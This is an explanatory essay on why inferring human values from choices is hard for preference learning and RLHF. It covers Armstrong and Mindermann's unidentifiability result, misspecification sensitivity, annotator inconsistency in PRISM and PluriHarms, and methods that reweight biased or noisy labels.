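Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer what people want from what they do. The learner looks for a reward function, which gives a number to every action in every situation, that would explain a person's behavior. Most methods assume that people either choose the best action or follow Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. For a choice between two options, Boltzmann rationality is the Bradley–Terry model with an adjustable amount of noise.

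Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner could infer without such an assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, the process that turns the reward function into behavior, biases included. The learner sees only the behavior, but to make its task as easy as possible, they assume it knows what the person would do in every situation.

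For any behavior and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behavior. The proof takes one line, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behavior. Such a planner fits every reward function equally well.

More realistic planners create the same problem. Suppose a person follows the frame in the disease problem, choosing the sure program whenever the text counts lives saved and the gamble whenever it counts deaths. At least three sets of values fit:

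- The person wants the sure program, and the wording about deaths misleads them.
- The person wants the gamble, and the wording about lives saved misleads them.
- The person wants the sure program under one wording and the gamble under the other, and makes no mistakes.

An AI choosing a real program for this person would pick the sure one, the gamble, or whichever one matched the wording of the report it received, depending on which of the three explanations it accepted. All three predict the same answer to every version of the problem, so asking again cannot show which one is right. A wrong guess could also lead to a large loss. Using a result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the AI does, some reward function fits the person's behavior and makes the AI's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

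When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both the planner and the reward function. Three very simple explanations fit any behavior. In one, the planner ignores rewards and the reward is always zero, so the person wants nothing. In another, the planner is perfectly rational and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does, so the person never makes a mistake. In the last, the planner always picks the worst action and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does, so every choice is a mistake. Each program is only slightly longer than the shortest description of the behavior, and no explanation can be much shorter than that.

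A realistic explanation has to be longer because it describes the person's biases in detail. For the experiment where social security numbers changed what students would pay, it would have to specify how strongly the number affected each person's price for each product, and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Simplicity also can't identify the right explanation among the realistic ones, because each has a counterpart of about the same length in which the person wants the exact opposite and the planner acts against the reward function.

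Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are longer, and they support this with examples rather than a proof. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the true explanation was very short. The problem of opposite values is harder to avoid, because it requires only that a program can reverse a sign in a few characters.

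People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behavior. These "normative assumptions", as they call them, include beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A learner needs some too. One might be that the wording of a report gives nobody a reason to care more about the same deaths. This rules out the explanation that a person whose answer changes with the wording makes no mistake, but it doesn't identify which of the two answers is the mistake. Asking the person may not help either. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, people disagreed about which answers to an Allais problem were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

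### How accurate must the model of the chooser be?

A learner with a model of the planner can rule out many reward functions. But no model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how much damage a slightly wrong one does.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which departures from Boltzmann rationality are harmless. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will still identify the best course of action if the person takes the best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally. Ranking every course of action correctly requires the person to actually be Boltzmann-rational, and only the amount of noise can differ from what the learner assumes.

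Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that a tiny error in the predicted behavior can produce a large error in the learned reward function. On their scale, the error is 0 if the learned and true reward functions rank all courses of action the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite order, and a tiny error in the predicted behavior can push it close to 1. This can happen when a person is nearly indifferent. Someone who chooses A over B 50.1% of the time behaves almost exactly like someone who does so 49.9% of the time, but they rank the two options in opposite order. Getting such a ranking wrong often does little harm, because the person barely prefers one option to the other, but the scale ignores the strength of preferences.

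Their result about time is more troubling. A discount factor is the share of a reward's value that remains after a day's wait. However small the error in the assumed discount factor, the learned reward function can be about 0.5 away from the true one, which means the two are almost unrelated.

Suppose a deal gives a person something worth 10 today and takes away something worth 10 tomorrow. If their discount factor is 0.90, the deal is worth 10 − 9 = 1 to them. A learner that knows this total and the discount factor can't tell how much the person values each part, but every pair of values that fits makes the deal worth 1. A learner that wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.91 might conclude that the person values today's part at −1,000 and tomorrow's at 1,100, because −1,000 + 0.91 × 1,100 is also 1. An AI that used those values with the real discount factor would calculate that the deal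 is worth −10 and refuse it, even though the person wants it.

Arbitrarily small errors about what each action leads to can also cause large errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting which reward functions a learner may consider could prevent some of these errors, provided the true one is still allowed. In the example, capping each reward at 20 would exclude the absurd answer.

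Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They too prove that a small error in the model of the chooser can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. But their proof constructs a person whose oddities fall exactly on the actions that the learner happened to observe, which they consider unlikely in practice. Under two further assumptions, they prove that

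average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the chooser.

Here the model's error measures how poorly its predicted probabilities match the person's real ones, and c is larger when choices depend more sharply on the reward. One assumption is that the data identify a single true reward function. The other, called strong log-concavity, roughly means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes it more attractive.

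Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated agents and with 10 people who played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The learner's model at first assumed a nearly perfect player. As the researchers shifted it toward how the people actually played, the learner estimated more accurately where they were trying to land, with no sudden failures.

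Skalse and Abate object that real data rarely determine a single reward function, and that Hong and colleagues do not establish when log-concavity should hold. The learner in the Lunar Lander experiment also had to find only one number, the position of the pad, whereas Skalse and Abate allow any reward function. A slightly wrong model of the chooser therefore seems to do limited damage when the learner has few values to find and knows roughly what they look like, but ordinary human values do not meet those conditions.

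### Biases can reveal values

A person's biases may also help a learner. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested this with simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's true reward function. Each simulated person had a reward function and one of eight kinds of irrationality, such as optimism, short-sightedness or random noise, and a learner inferred the reward from the person's behavior. When the learner knew the kind and degree of irrationality, every kind except a bias modeled on prospect theory could, at some strengths, reveal more about the reward than perfectly rational behavior did.

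Irrational behavior can reveal more than rational behavior because it sometimes varies more with what the person wants. In one simulation, a driver had to merge into traffic, and the learner had to work out which of four reward functions the driver had. A driver who planned far ahead merged much the same way under all four, so the learner did no better than guessing. A short-sighted driver went off the road to overtake if it cared a lot about speed, and merged otherwise. Watching the short-sighted driver raised the average probability the learner gave the right reward function from 25% to about 50%. Noise can help for the same reason. If someone chooses A over B 70% of the time, a learner can estimate roughly how much they prefer A, whereas if they always choose A, it can tell only that they prefer it.

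Chan and colleagues also had the learner assume Boltzmann rationality when the simulated person had a different bias. Its conclusions could then be worse than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its initial guess. For example, a short-sighted agent in a grid goes to a small nearby reward because it doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger. A learner that knew the type of bias but assumed the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

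### Six accounts of inconsistent choice

Human choices offer a learnable target only if something stable lies behind them, obtainable data can identify it, and it is worth serving on the person's behalf. The table applies these conditions to three versions of the noise defense and three of the ecological rationality defense.

| Account of the choices | What a learner could recover | What it must already know | What happens if that is false | Learnable target? |
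|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed values with symmetric error | The ranking, and the relative sizes of the gaps | Errors favor neither option, and noise is equal across questions | It treats a regular mistake as a value | Yes |
| Consistent rankings that vary | One ranking for each context, or the mixture of rankings | Which context applies, or full rankings of three or more options | It overrides real preferences, or acts on slips | Yes if it can observe the context; otherwise often not identifiable |
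| Imprecision that biases choices | The undistorted values | How the distortion works, and that values stay fixed when it changes | It confuses distortion with taste | Only with a good model of the distortion |
| Choices that respond to information | Values for outcomes | What the person believed | It infers the wrong values, even opposite ones | Yes if it can measure beliefs |
| Limited resources used to pursue a goal | The goal | What the person considered, and the general kind of goal | It finds contradictions, or the wrong goal | Only if the kind of goal is known |
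| Rules of thumb with no utility behind them | The rule | A goal from outside the choices | It applies the rule where it fails, or serves the wrong goal | The rule is learnable, but not a utility |

### Fixed values with symmetric error

Values are easiest to recover if incoherence is just noise and the log odds of choosing A over B are β(v(A) − v(B)), where v is utility and β is larger when the person makes fewer errors. Doubling every gap in utility and halving β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so a learner can recover only the relative sizes of the gaps. A wrong guess about the overall amount of noise is therefore harmless, because it rescales every gap equally.

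The learner has to know that errors favor neither option. Otherwise it will mistake a consistent error for a value, however much data it has, although response times can reveal some of these errors.

The learner also has to know that the noise is the same for every question. Suppose a person chooses A over B 90% of the time and C over D 70% of the time. The fitted gaps in value are 2.2 and 0.85, so an AI that had to choose between securing A instead of B and securing C instead of D would secure A. But if C and D are harder to compare, the person may be making more errors on that question and may care more about getting C instead of D. In that case, the AI would rank each pair correctly but make the wrong trade-off between them.

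A good fit to the Bradley–Terry model does not prove that a person's utilities produced the data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the model fits exactly whenever the winning and losing answers come independently from two sources. Developers could arrange this by having one generator write good answers and another write bad ones. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the winning source and its probability under the losing source.

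### Consistent rankings that vary

Suppose a person ranks three options A, B, C on 60% of days and B, C, A on the other 40%. A then beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B always beats C. That makes A the favorite, but if the person compares every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model scores B highest.

With equal numbers of comparisons, the fitted scores follow the share of comparisons that each option wins. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, or 70% overall. A wins 60% overall, and C wins 20%. The best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, which lead to these predictions:

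| Comparison | Actual | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no scores can reproduce the data, fitting the model finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones on average, with more weight on pairs that people compare more often. Here, those scores put A and B in the wrong order. If the person compared only A and B, A would score higher. Adding C reverses the order, even though the person never prefers C to B.

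Whether B is a bad choice for this person depends on how bad each outcome is for them, which the comparisons do not record. If an AI has to provide the same option every day, A gives the person their last choice on 40% of days, and B gives them their second choice on 60%. B is better on average if a day with their last choice is more than 1.5 times as bad for them as a day with their second choice. The Bradley–Terry model favors B without any information about how bad each outcome is.

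Hidden context is anything that affects a choice but is missing from the data, such as a person's mood or the evaluator's identity. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) covers how to understand and account for it in RLHF. If a learner can observe the context, the problem largely disappears. For instance, if a person consistently ranks options one way at work and another way at home, the learner can fit a separate set of scores that reproduces each ranking.

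If the context stays hidden, pairwise comparisons may not even reveal which rankings the person holds. Raheja and Pochhi report a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying a mixture of different types of evaluators requires rankings of three or more answers, not just pairwise comparisons. Suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C on half of days and C, B, A on the rest, while another alternates between B, A, C and C, A, B. Both people split 50–50 on every pair, but B is a safe middle choice for the first person and A is for the second. Asking each person to rank all three options on a single day would reveal the difference.

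Not every mixture has this problem. In the 60–40 example, the person always prefers B to C, so only three rankings are possible, and the other two percentages determine how common each one is.

The learner also has to treat the changes in ranking as real. If it treats them as slips and follows the majority, it will give this person A on the 40% of days when they like A least.

### Imprecision that biases choices

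The person described earlier values money linearly, but their impressions of sums shrink toward $10, keeping 80% of the distance on a logarithmic scale. An amount x then feels like 10 × (x/10)^0.8, which is proportional to x^0.8. This person makes the same choices as someone who sees every amount clearly but whose utility is x^0.8. Both take $10 over a 50% chance of $22. For the first person, this is a mistake that costs $1 on average, while the second dislikes risk.

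If a learner mistakes the first person's distortion for a taste, it will keep turning down gambles that person would want if they saw the amounts clearly. If it makes the opposite mistake with the second person, it will push them into gambles they dislike. This is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe, since the two people behave identically but differ in both planner and reward function.

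Experimenters could separate them by changing the distortion. According to the theory, the share of the distance that a person should keep depends on how much the sums in a setting vary. If the variance of the sums halves while the errors stay the same, the best share falls from 80% to two thirds. The first person would become more cautious, and the second wouldn't change. But this test makes the normative assumption that neither person's real attitude to risk depends on the setting. If someone's real tastes did shift with the setting, experimenters could mistake that shift for an effect of the distortion.

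Chan and colleagues' results suggest that the learner may not need to know the exact strength of the distortion. However, this distortion most resembles their bias modeled on prospect theory, which also compresses large amounts. That was the only bias that never made behavior more informative than rational choice, so the right model of imprecision should help a learner avoid errors more than it helps the learner gain insight into values.

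### Choices that respond to information

If a person changes their choices because a question tells them something, their values for outcomes may still be stable. A learner can recover these values if it knows what the person believed.

The shopper who compares air purifiers by an unfamiliar rating, for instance, will pay $20 to move up one purifier but not $40 to move up two. If each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three purifiers the same score. But if the learner knows that the shopper treats the gap between the two ratings on display as one typical step, it can infer that the shopper values a typical step at between $20 and $40. An AI could then find out how much the ratings really vary and use that range to estimate what each purifier is worth to the shopper. This would help more than copying the shopper's choices, which rest on a mistaken idea of the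 scale.

If the learner is wrong about a person's beliefs, it may infer the opposite of what the person wants. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a strong hand that only four tens could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet, and two explanations fit that decision. She may have judged by the cards, thought she would probably win, and wanted the money. Or she may have judged by Bob's confidence, thought he would probably win, and wanted to flatter him by losing.

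Learners can reduce the risk by measuring beliefs separately, as Sher and McKenzie did when they asked people what they had inferred about the average basketball player. For framing effects, this also tests whether the defense applies. If people infer nothing from the wording and still change their answers, they are only reacting to the words, and a learner that attributes the change to a hidden belief is mistaken.

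### Limited resources used to pursue a goal

A learner can recover a stable goal from a person's shortcuts if it knows what the shortcuts leave out. The hurried shopper with the catalog bought b once and a once, although both were on sale each time. A learner that assumes the shopper read the whole catalog will find these choices contradictory. If it knows that the shopper looked at only two items each time, one of them c, it will correctly conclude that the shopper prefers both a and b to c. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues, who found that a wrong assumption about which options a person considered can sometimes be catastrophic for inference.

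Resource rationality also provides one of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann think a learner needs. If people make good use of limited computing power, the learner can rule out the possibility that they always pick the worst action by their own values, and so want the opposite of everything they choose.

But a learner can't check whether someone is making good use of limited resources without knowing something about that person's goal. The models of decoys and selective integration assume that people want the highest expected value or total score. A learner that made this assumption about someone who also cared about safety would treat their caution as a side effect of limited computing power.

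A defender might hope to find the goal in evolution. Shortcuts that look irrational now may have made the best use of limited brains in the environments where humans evolved, and a learner could use this to judge which planners are likely. Armstrong and Mindermann reject the idea because it would be very hard to apply and because it works only if people want roughly what evolution selected for, which they plainly don't. For example, a learner that assumed they did would classify a couple's use of contraception as an error.

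The objection applies to any defense that judges people's rules by how well they served survival or reproduction. It does not affect a defense that judges a rule by the person's own goals, but the learner then has to find out those goals some other way.

### Rules of thumb with no utility behind them

The Bradley–Terry model can miss a simple rule. Someone who follows the priority heuristic always makes the same choices among Tversky's five gambles, taking the larger prize when the gambles are one or two steps apart and the better chance when they are three or four steps apart. Each gamble is therefore chosen in two of its four comparisons. If the person compares every pair equally often, the model gives all five gambles the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every pair. An AI that learned only these scores would conclude that the person doesn't care which gamble they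 get.

A learner that looked for a rule would do far better. From the same ten choices, it could work out that the person ignores differences of up to 2/24 in the chance of winning and acts on differences of 3/24 or more. It would then predict every answer correctly. The rule is stable, and the choices leave only a narrow range for its threshold.

An AI acting for the person could only follow the rule, because there is no ranking behind it. If the AI copied the priority heuristic, it would always take a sure $2,000 over a 95% chance of $4,000, even when that served the person badly.

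The developers cannot judge when the rule fails unless they know what it is for, and they cannot learn that from the choices alone. If they assume the goal is money, the AI will take the gamble, which is the wrong decision for someone who needs the $2,000 to pay the rent.

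## Which defense fits the feedback used to train language models?

To learn why an annotator's choices are inconsistent, developers need the same person to judge the same thing more than once. Most training datasets contain few such repeats. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examine two datasets that contain repeats or something close to them. They argue that many of the answers developers train on may not express preferences at all.

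### How often annotators contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues analyzed two datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. *PluriHarms* (2026) paid people on the crowdsourcing platform Prolific to rate how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used software that compares the meanings of sentences to find pairs of similar prompts, then counted how often one person's two scores differed by at least 15 points. This happened in 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

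Both figures include reasonable differences. In PRISM, 136 pairs with identical prompts had the gap, but the chatbot's answers were also identical in only 65. In the other 71, the person scored two different answers, and one may have been better. An appendix applies the same similarity threshold to a much larger set of 43,933 pairs and reports a gap in 54.9%, but this is weak evidence about consistency if many of those pairs are also different answers to the same prompt.

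The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by 90 to 100 people. A researcher judged three of the pairs equivalent and the other four to differ in harmfulness. In one of those four, one prompt asks how a school records grades and the other asks which personal details it records. The paper's breakdown implies that in about 106 of the 240 pairs of scores with a gap, the person simply gave the more harmful prompt the higher score.

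The three equivalent pairs give a better measure. People's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | Scores more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
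| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

The app prompts look like noise. Many annotators changed their scores a lot, but the changes nearly canceled out. On the reactor prompts, scores shifted 15 points in one direction, and noise that favors neither wording would not produce that. The shift could be a framing effect, but the two wordings may also tell people different things. One mentions raising reactivity rapidly and ignoring alarms, while the other mentions maximizing power output, so a reader might suspect sabotage in the first case and reckless management in the second. Nobody asked the annotators what they had inferred, so we can't tell from the scores whether the defense from information applies.

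### Is there an opinion behind the answer?

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues took the 44 cases in PRISM where the same person had scored the same answer from the same AI model to the same prompt, with a gap of at least 15 points. They sorted these cases into four types:

| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no opinion but has to answer | 25 | Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for a chatbot's reply to "Hello" |
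| Constructed preference: the person forms a judgment on the spot | 14 | Scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model |
| Measurement artifact: the person misreads the task or the answer | 4 | Scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Scores of 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political statement |

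Non-attitudes are a problem for the noise defense, which assumes there is a stable value behind the errors. If a person with no opinion about the greeting gives answers of 10, 50 and 100, their average of 53 doesn't estimate anything. The idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their earlier answers.

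The sorting is weak evidence about how common each type is. Ghafouri and colleagues selected cases that already had a large gap, so these 44 cases cannot show how often people contradict themselves on identical items. They also classified cases largely by content, labeling all 18 that involved greetings and other generic exchanges as non-attitudes because they could not think of a preference someone might have about them. They did not require the surrounding conversations to match, although the paper describes PRISM scores as judgments of whole conversations. A polite reply may deserve a higher score after a helpful exchange than after a frustrating one.

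Both datasets also contain scores, but developers usually train on comparisons. Someone who scores the same answer 60 one day and 80 the next might still choose it over a worse answer every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They are more concerned about judgments of harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

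### Why a difference in direction matters

In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent annotators changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix's simulations of five-person panels, panels of consistent annotators reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all annotators on 17 prompts, and panels of inconsistent annotators did so on 11.

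If inconsistency were symmetric noise around a shared opinion, this gap should not exist. For a prompt that deserves a score of 70, careful people might give scores from 65 to 75 and careless people from 40 to 100, but both groups would average 70. Removing the careless group would make the average steadier without moving it. With a 13-point gap, the average score depends on who is on the panel, and collecting more scores from the same mix of people would not change that.

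However, this measure of inconsistency compares a person's scores for different prompts, not repeated ratings of the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues took each person's scores for all the prompts on one theme, such as privacy or self-harm, measured how much they varied, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the person's scores vary as much within a theme as they do across all themes.

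A careful reader could have a high ratio. Suppose three of five prompts about a dangerous subject are harmful and two are innocent questions. Someone who reacts only to the subject scores all five at 90. Someone who reads the details gives 90 to the harmful three and 10 to the other two, for an average of 58. The second person's scores vary more within the theme and are lower on average, so this person looks inconsistent and permissive despite making no mistakes. Filtering would then remove the most careful readers.

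Random answers can also create a gap, because they average about 50 on a 100-point scale and so pull down the average for harmful prompts. They are unlikely to explain a 13-point gap, though. The 14 prompts in the seven pairs averaged about 55, so if they are typical, even completely random answers would lower the average by only about five points.

The gap is therefore evidence against symmetric error around a shared opinion, but it does not show that the inconsistent annotators are wrong. Each person may still err symmetrically around their own opinion, with lenient people happening to be less consistent.

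Ghafouri and colleagues expect the objection that a richer noise model, with separate settings for each annotator and item, could account for all of these patterns. They accept that such models are available but argue that developers should respond differently to each type of answer, by discarding non-attitudes, fixing the task when people misunderstand it, and interpreting constructed preferences with caution. A model that treats all of these as points on one noise distribution can't distinguish an answer that contains no information about values from one that is informative as long as the wording stays the same.

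A noise model could estimate the probability that an answer belongs to each type. But it would need repeated answers, because a single score of 50 for a greeting looks the same whether or not it reflects an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that if someone prefers A to B in 75% of contexts, developers can defensibly treat this as a weak preference for A, as a random-utility model would.

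### Agreement between annotators

Figures on agreement between people are easier to find but harder to interpret. Wenbin Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human choices between chatbot answers. Their choices matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time, compared with 63% agreement between researchers and annotators in the original dataset. When the experiment secretly swapped the answer a participant had chosen for the other one, participants failed to notice 91% of the time.

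Slips alone could explain 63% agreement. If two people share a preference and each errs independently 24.5% of the time, they will agree 63% of the time, because 0.755² + 0.245² is about 0.63. But two people who never err and who disagree about 37% of the pairs would produce the same figure. Developers should collect more labels and take the majority in the first case, but in the second the majority would overrule real preferences. Wu cites work that found diverging preferences in more than 30% of examples and attributed them to systematic causes rather than random noise.

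### Repeated labels and annotator-specific noise

Developers who think that inconsistency is noise can ask for several labels on each comparison. This works well when people usually choose the better answer, but it becomes expensive on difficult pairs. By a formula in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, identifying the better answer at least 90% of the time takes at least 64 labels if people choose it 55% of the time, and at least 256 if they choose it 52.5% of the time.

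Another approach is to estimate how reliable each annotator is. The Bradley–Terry model then becomes

P(annotator i prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βᵢ(r(A) − r(B)))),

where βᵢ is higher for more consistent annotators. Everyone shares the scores r, but a choice by someone with a low βᵢ has less influence on them. If one person chooses A over B 90% of the time and another does so 70% of the time, the model can explain both with the same gap in scores by giving the first person a β about 2.6 times as high. Researchers including Yamagata and colleagues (2024) have developed methods that estimate the scores and each annotator's reliability together.

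The method assumes that unreliable people want the same things as reliable ones. A smaller β moves a person's choices closer to 50–50 but never reverses them, so the model can't describe someone who consistently prefers a different answer. The method also treats reliability as a trait of the person. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency varied more between themes than between people, and that age, politics and other personal characteristics predicted almost none of it. The same person might need a higher β for some themes than for others.

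Ghafouri and colleagues suggest weighting each annotator's choices by how consistently that annotator answers repeated questions. They did not train a reward model this way, and they say nobody yet knows whether the weighting would improve one.

### Giving less weight to suspected biases

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each choice. They assume that people have true preferences that cognitive biases sometimes obscure. Another language model, acting as a judge, estimates the probability D that the person's choice reflects a bias, and the method then sets

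β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D))).

θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. For example, with θ = 0.5 and k = 10, β is about 0.02 for a choice that the judge rates 90% likely to be biased and about 0.98 for one it rates 10% likely to be biased. When two answers have similar scores, a choice changes those scores in proportion to its β, so the first choice has about one fiftieth of the influence of the second.

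The judge assesses the choice as well as the question. One example is the Linda problem, in which people read about a former student activist and tend to think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If the method gave less weight to every answer to this question, it would also discount the correct ones.

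Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions written to trigger known biases. The larger of their two datasets has about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. They paired a correct answer with a biased one and simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer at a set rate. They then trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train Mistral-7B, a small language model that initially answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly.

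| Share of simulated choices for the biased answer | Correct after training, fixed β | Correct after training, adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 in 4 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 in 6 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

In the fixed-β results, the errors mostly went the same way. Three quarters of the choices were wrong, and the language model learned to be wrong almost every time.

The improvement depends on how well the judge already recognizes the bias. For the 21 biases it recognized more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points over fixed β, but for the four it recognized less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most one point. Horter and colleagues also used correct answers to set θ and k. For some biases the judge tended to misidentify which answer was biased, so they reversed its verdicts after checking it against 20 labeled examples per bias.

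A knowledgeable judge can identify the mistakes when a question has a correct answer. When a question has no agreed answer, as in the disease problem, the judge would need a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but point out that they reinterpret choices only where psychologists have long documented that people choose less rationally.

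### Differences that people fail to notice

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* uses a different explanation for weak preferences. People may notice some differences between answers easily and miss others. For each pair of answers, the model is

log odds of choosing A over B = η + β(R(A) − R(B)).

R is the score the person would give after careful thought, β measures how well the person notices the difference between the two answers, and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for a familiar format. Suppose η is zero and people choose A over B 55% of the time, which gives log odds of 0.2. The answers may be nearly equal, with a gap of 0.2 that people notice fully (β = 1). Or A may be much better, with a gap of 2 that people barely notice (β = 0.1). The usual reward model assumes the first case, but the second would fit if B were confident and fluent but contained a subtle error.

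Uneven attention can also put answers in the wrong order. Suppose A, B and C deserve scores of 2, 1 and 0, and people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. The majority is right about every pair. But if people compare all the pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first, because people notice B's advantage over C far more easily than A's larger advantage over C.

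These percentages are close to those of the person described earlier, who ranked the options A, B, C on 60% of days and B, C, A on the rest. For that person, B may be the better choice. But if people fail to notice what is good about A, the AI should always choose A. Comparisons alone might not show which explanation is right.

Response times, which researchers have used to identify cycles, could help here too. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* tests this with existing data from 25 people who made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the true difference for each judgment. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

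The researcher measured in bits how much each observation revealed, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin flip. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how large the difference was. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, which is small for one judgment but hundreds of times more than the choice carried.

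Applying this to feedback on chatbot answers is harder. Longer answers take more time to read, whatever their quality. An annotator who misses a hidden flaw may also choose quickly and confidently, so the response time would suggest a strong preference for the worse answer. According to Horter and colleagues, Singhal and colleagues (2024) have already adjusted β in a reward model using signals such as time spent and clicks. They tested how the reward model responded to features such as accuracy and length, but not whether the adjustment reduced cognitive bias.

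### Models that allow cycles

Researchers can also drop the assumption that each answer has a single score. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* provides some evidence that single scores miss something, using votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two language models' answers. The analysis covered 15,001 votes on 32 models, after excluding ties and rarely compared pairs. About 4.2% of the variation in log odds was cyclic, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where single scores were correct. Only 0.8% of the simulations produced a share that large.

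The aggregate votes do contain cycles, but the cycles are weak. Single scores fitted the votes almost as well as any model could, and the evidence for cycles weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side. The votes also came from many people with different prompts. Experiments find cyclical preferences in only a minority of individuals, even with gambles designed to produce them, so disagreement between people is at least as likely to have caused these cycles as cycles within individuals.

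General preference models, such as the multidimensional reward model mentioned earlier, predict the result of each comparison directly. They can, for example, give each answer a point on a plane instead of a score. If A is at (a₁, a₂) and B is at (b₁, b₂), the log odds that people prefer A can be set to a₁b₂ − a₂b₁. Three answers spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 then form a cycle in which each beats the next about 70% of the time.

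A language model trained on such predictions has no highest score to reach. Nash learning, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead trains the model to produce a mixture of answers that no other answer beats more than half the time. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%, that mixture is 40% A, 20% B and 40% C.

Whether this mixture serves people depends on where the cycle comes from. If different people prefer different answers, it gives each of them a chance of getting the one they want, but if tired annotators kept making the same mistakes, the AI will sometimes give an answer that nobody would choose on reflection. Nash learning can also help when there is no cycle. In the example where people notice B's advantage most easily, A beats each of the other answers 60% of the time, so Nash learning would always choose A, while a standard reward model would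 favor B.

### How much detail should a reward model see?

A reward model cannot fit a cycle among answers that it can't tell apart. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, build on this point. A reward model first converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then calculates a score from it. They prove that the model's error beyond the unavoidable minimum has two parts:

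excess error = embedding loss + agreement cost.

The embedding loss comes from treating different answers as the same, while the agreement cost comes from patterns in people's choices that no single score can fit. In this model, every annotator has consistent values and makes random errors, and the cycles appear only when developers pool the choices of people who disagree.

Suppose people comparing three answers prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each two thirds of the time. X has one feature, Y has another, and Z has both. A model that sees only X's feature can't tell X from Z, so it has to predict 50% for that pair, and its error is all embedding loss. A model that sees both features can tell all three answers apart, but the best it can do is give them equal scores and predict 50% for every pair. Its total error is the same, but all of it is agreement cost.

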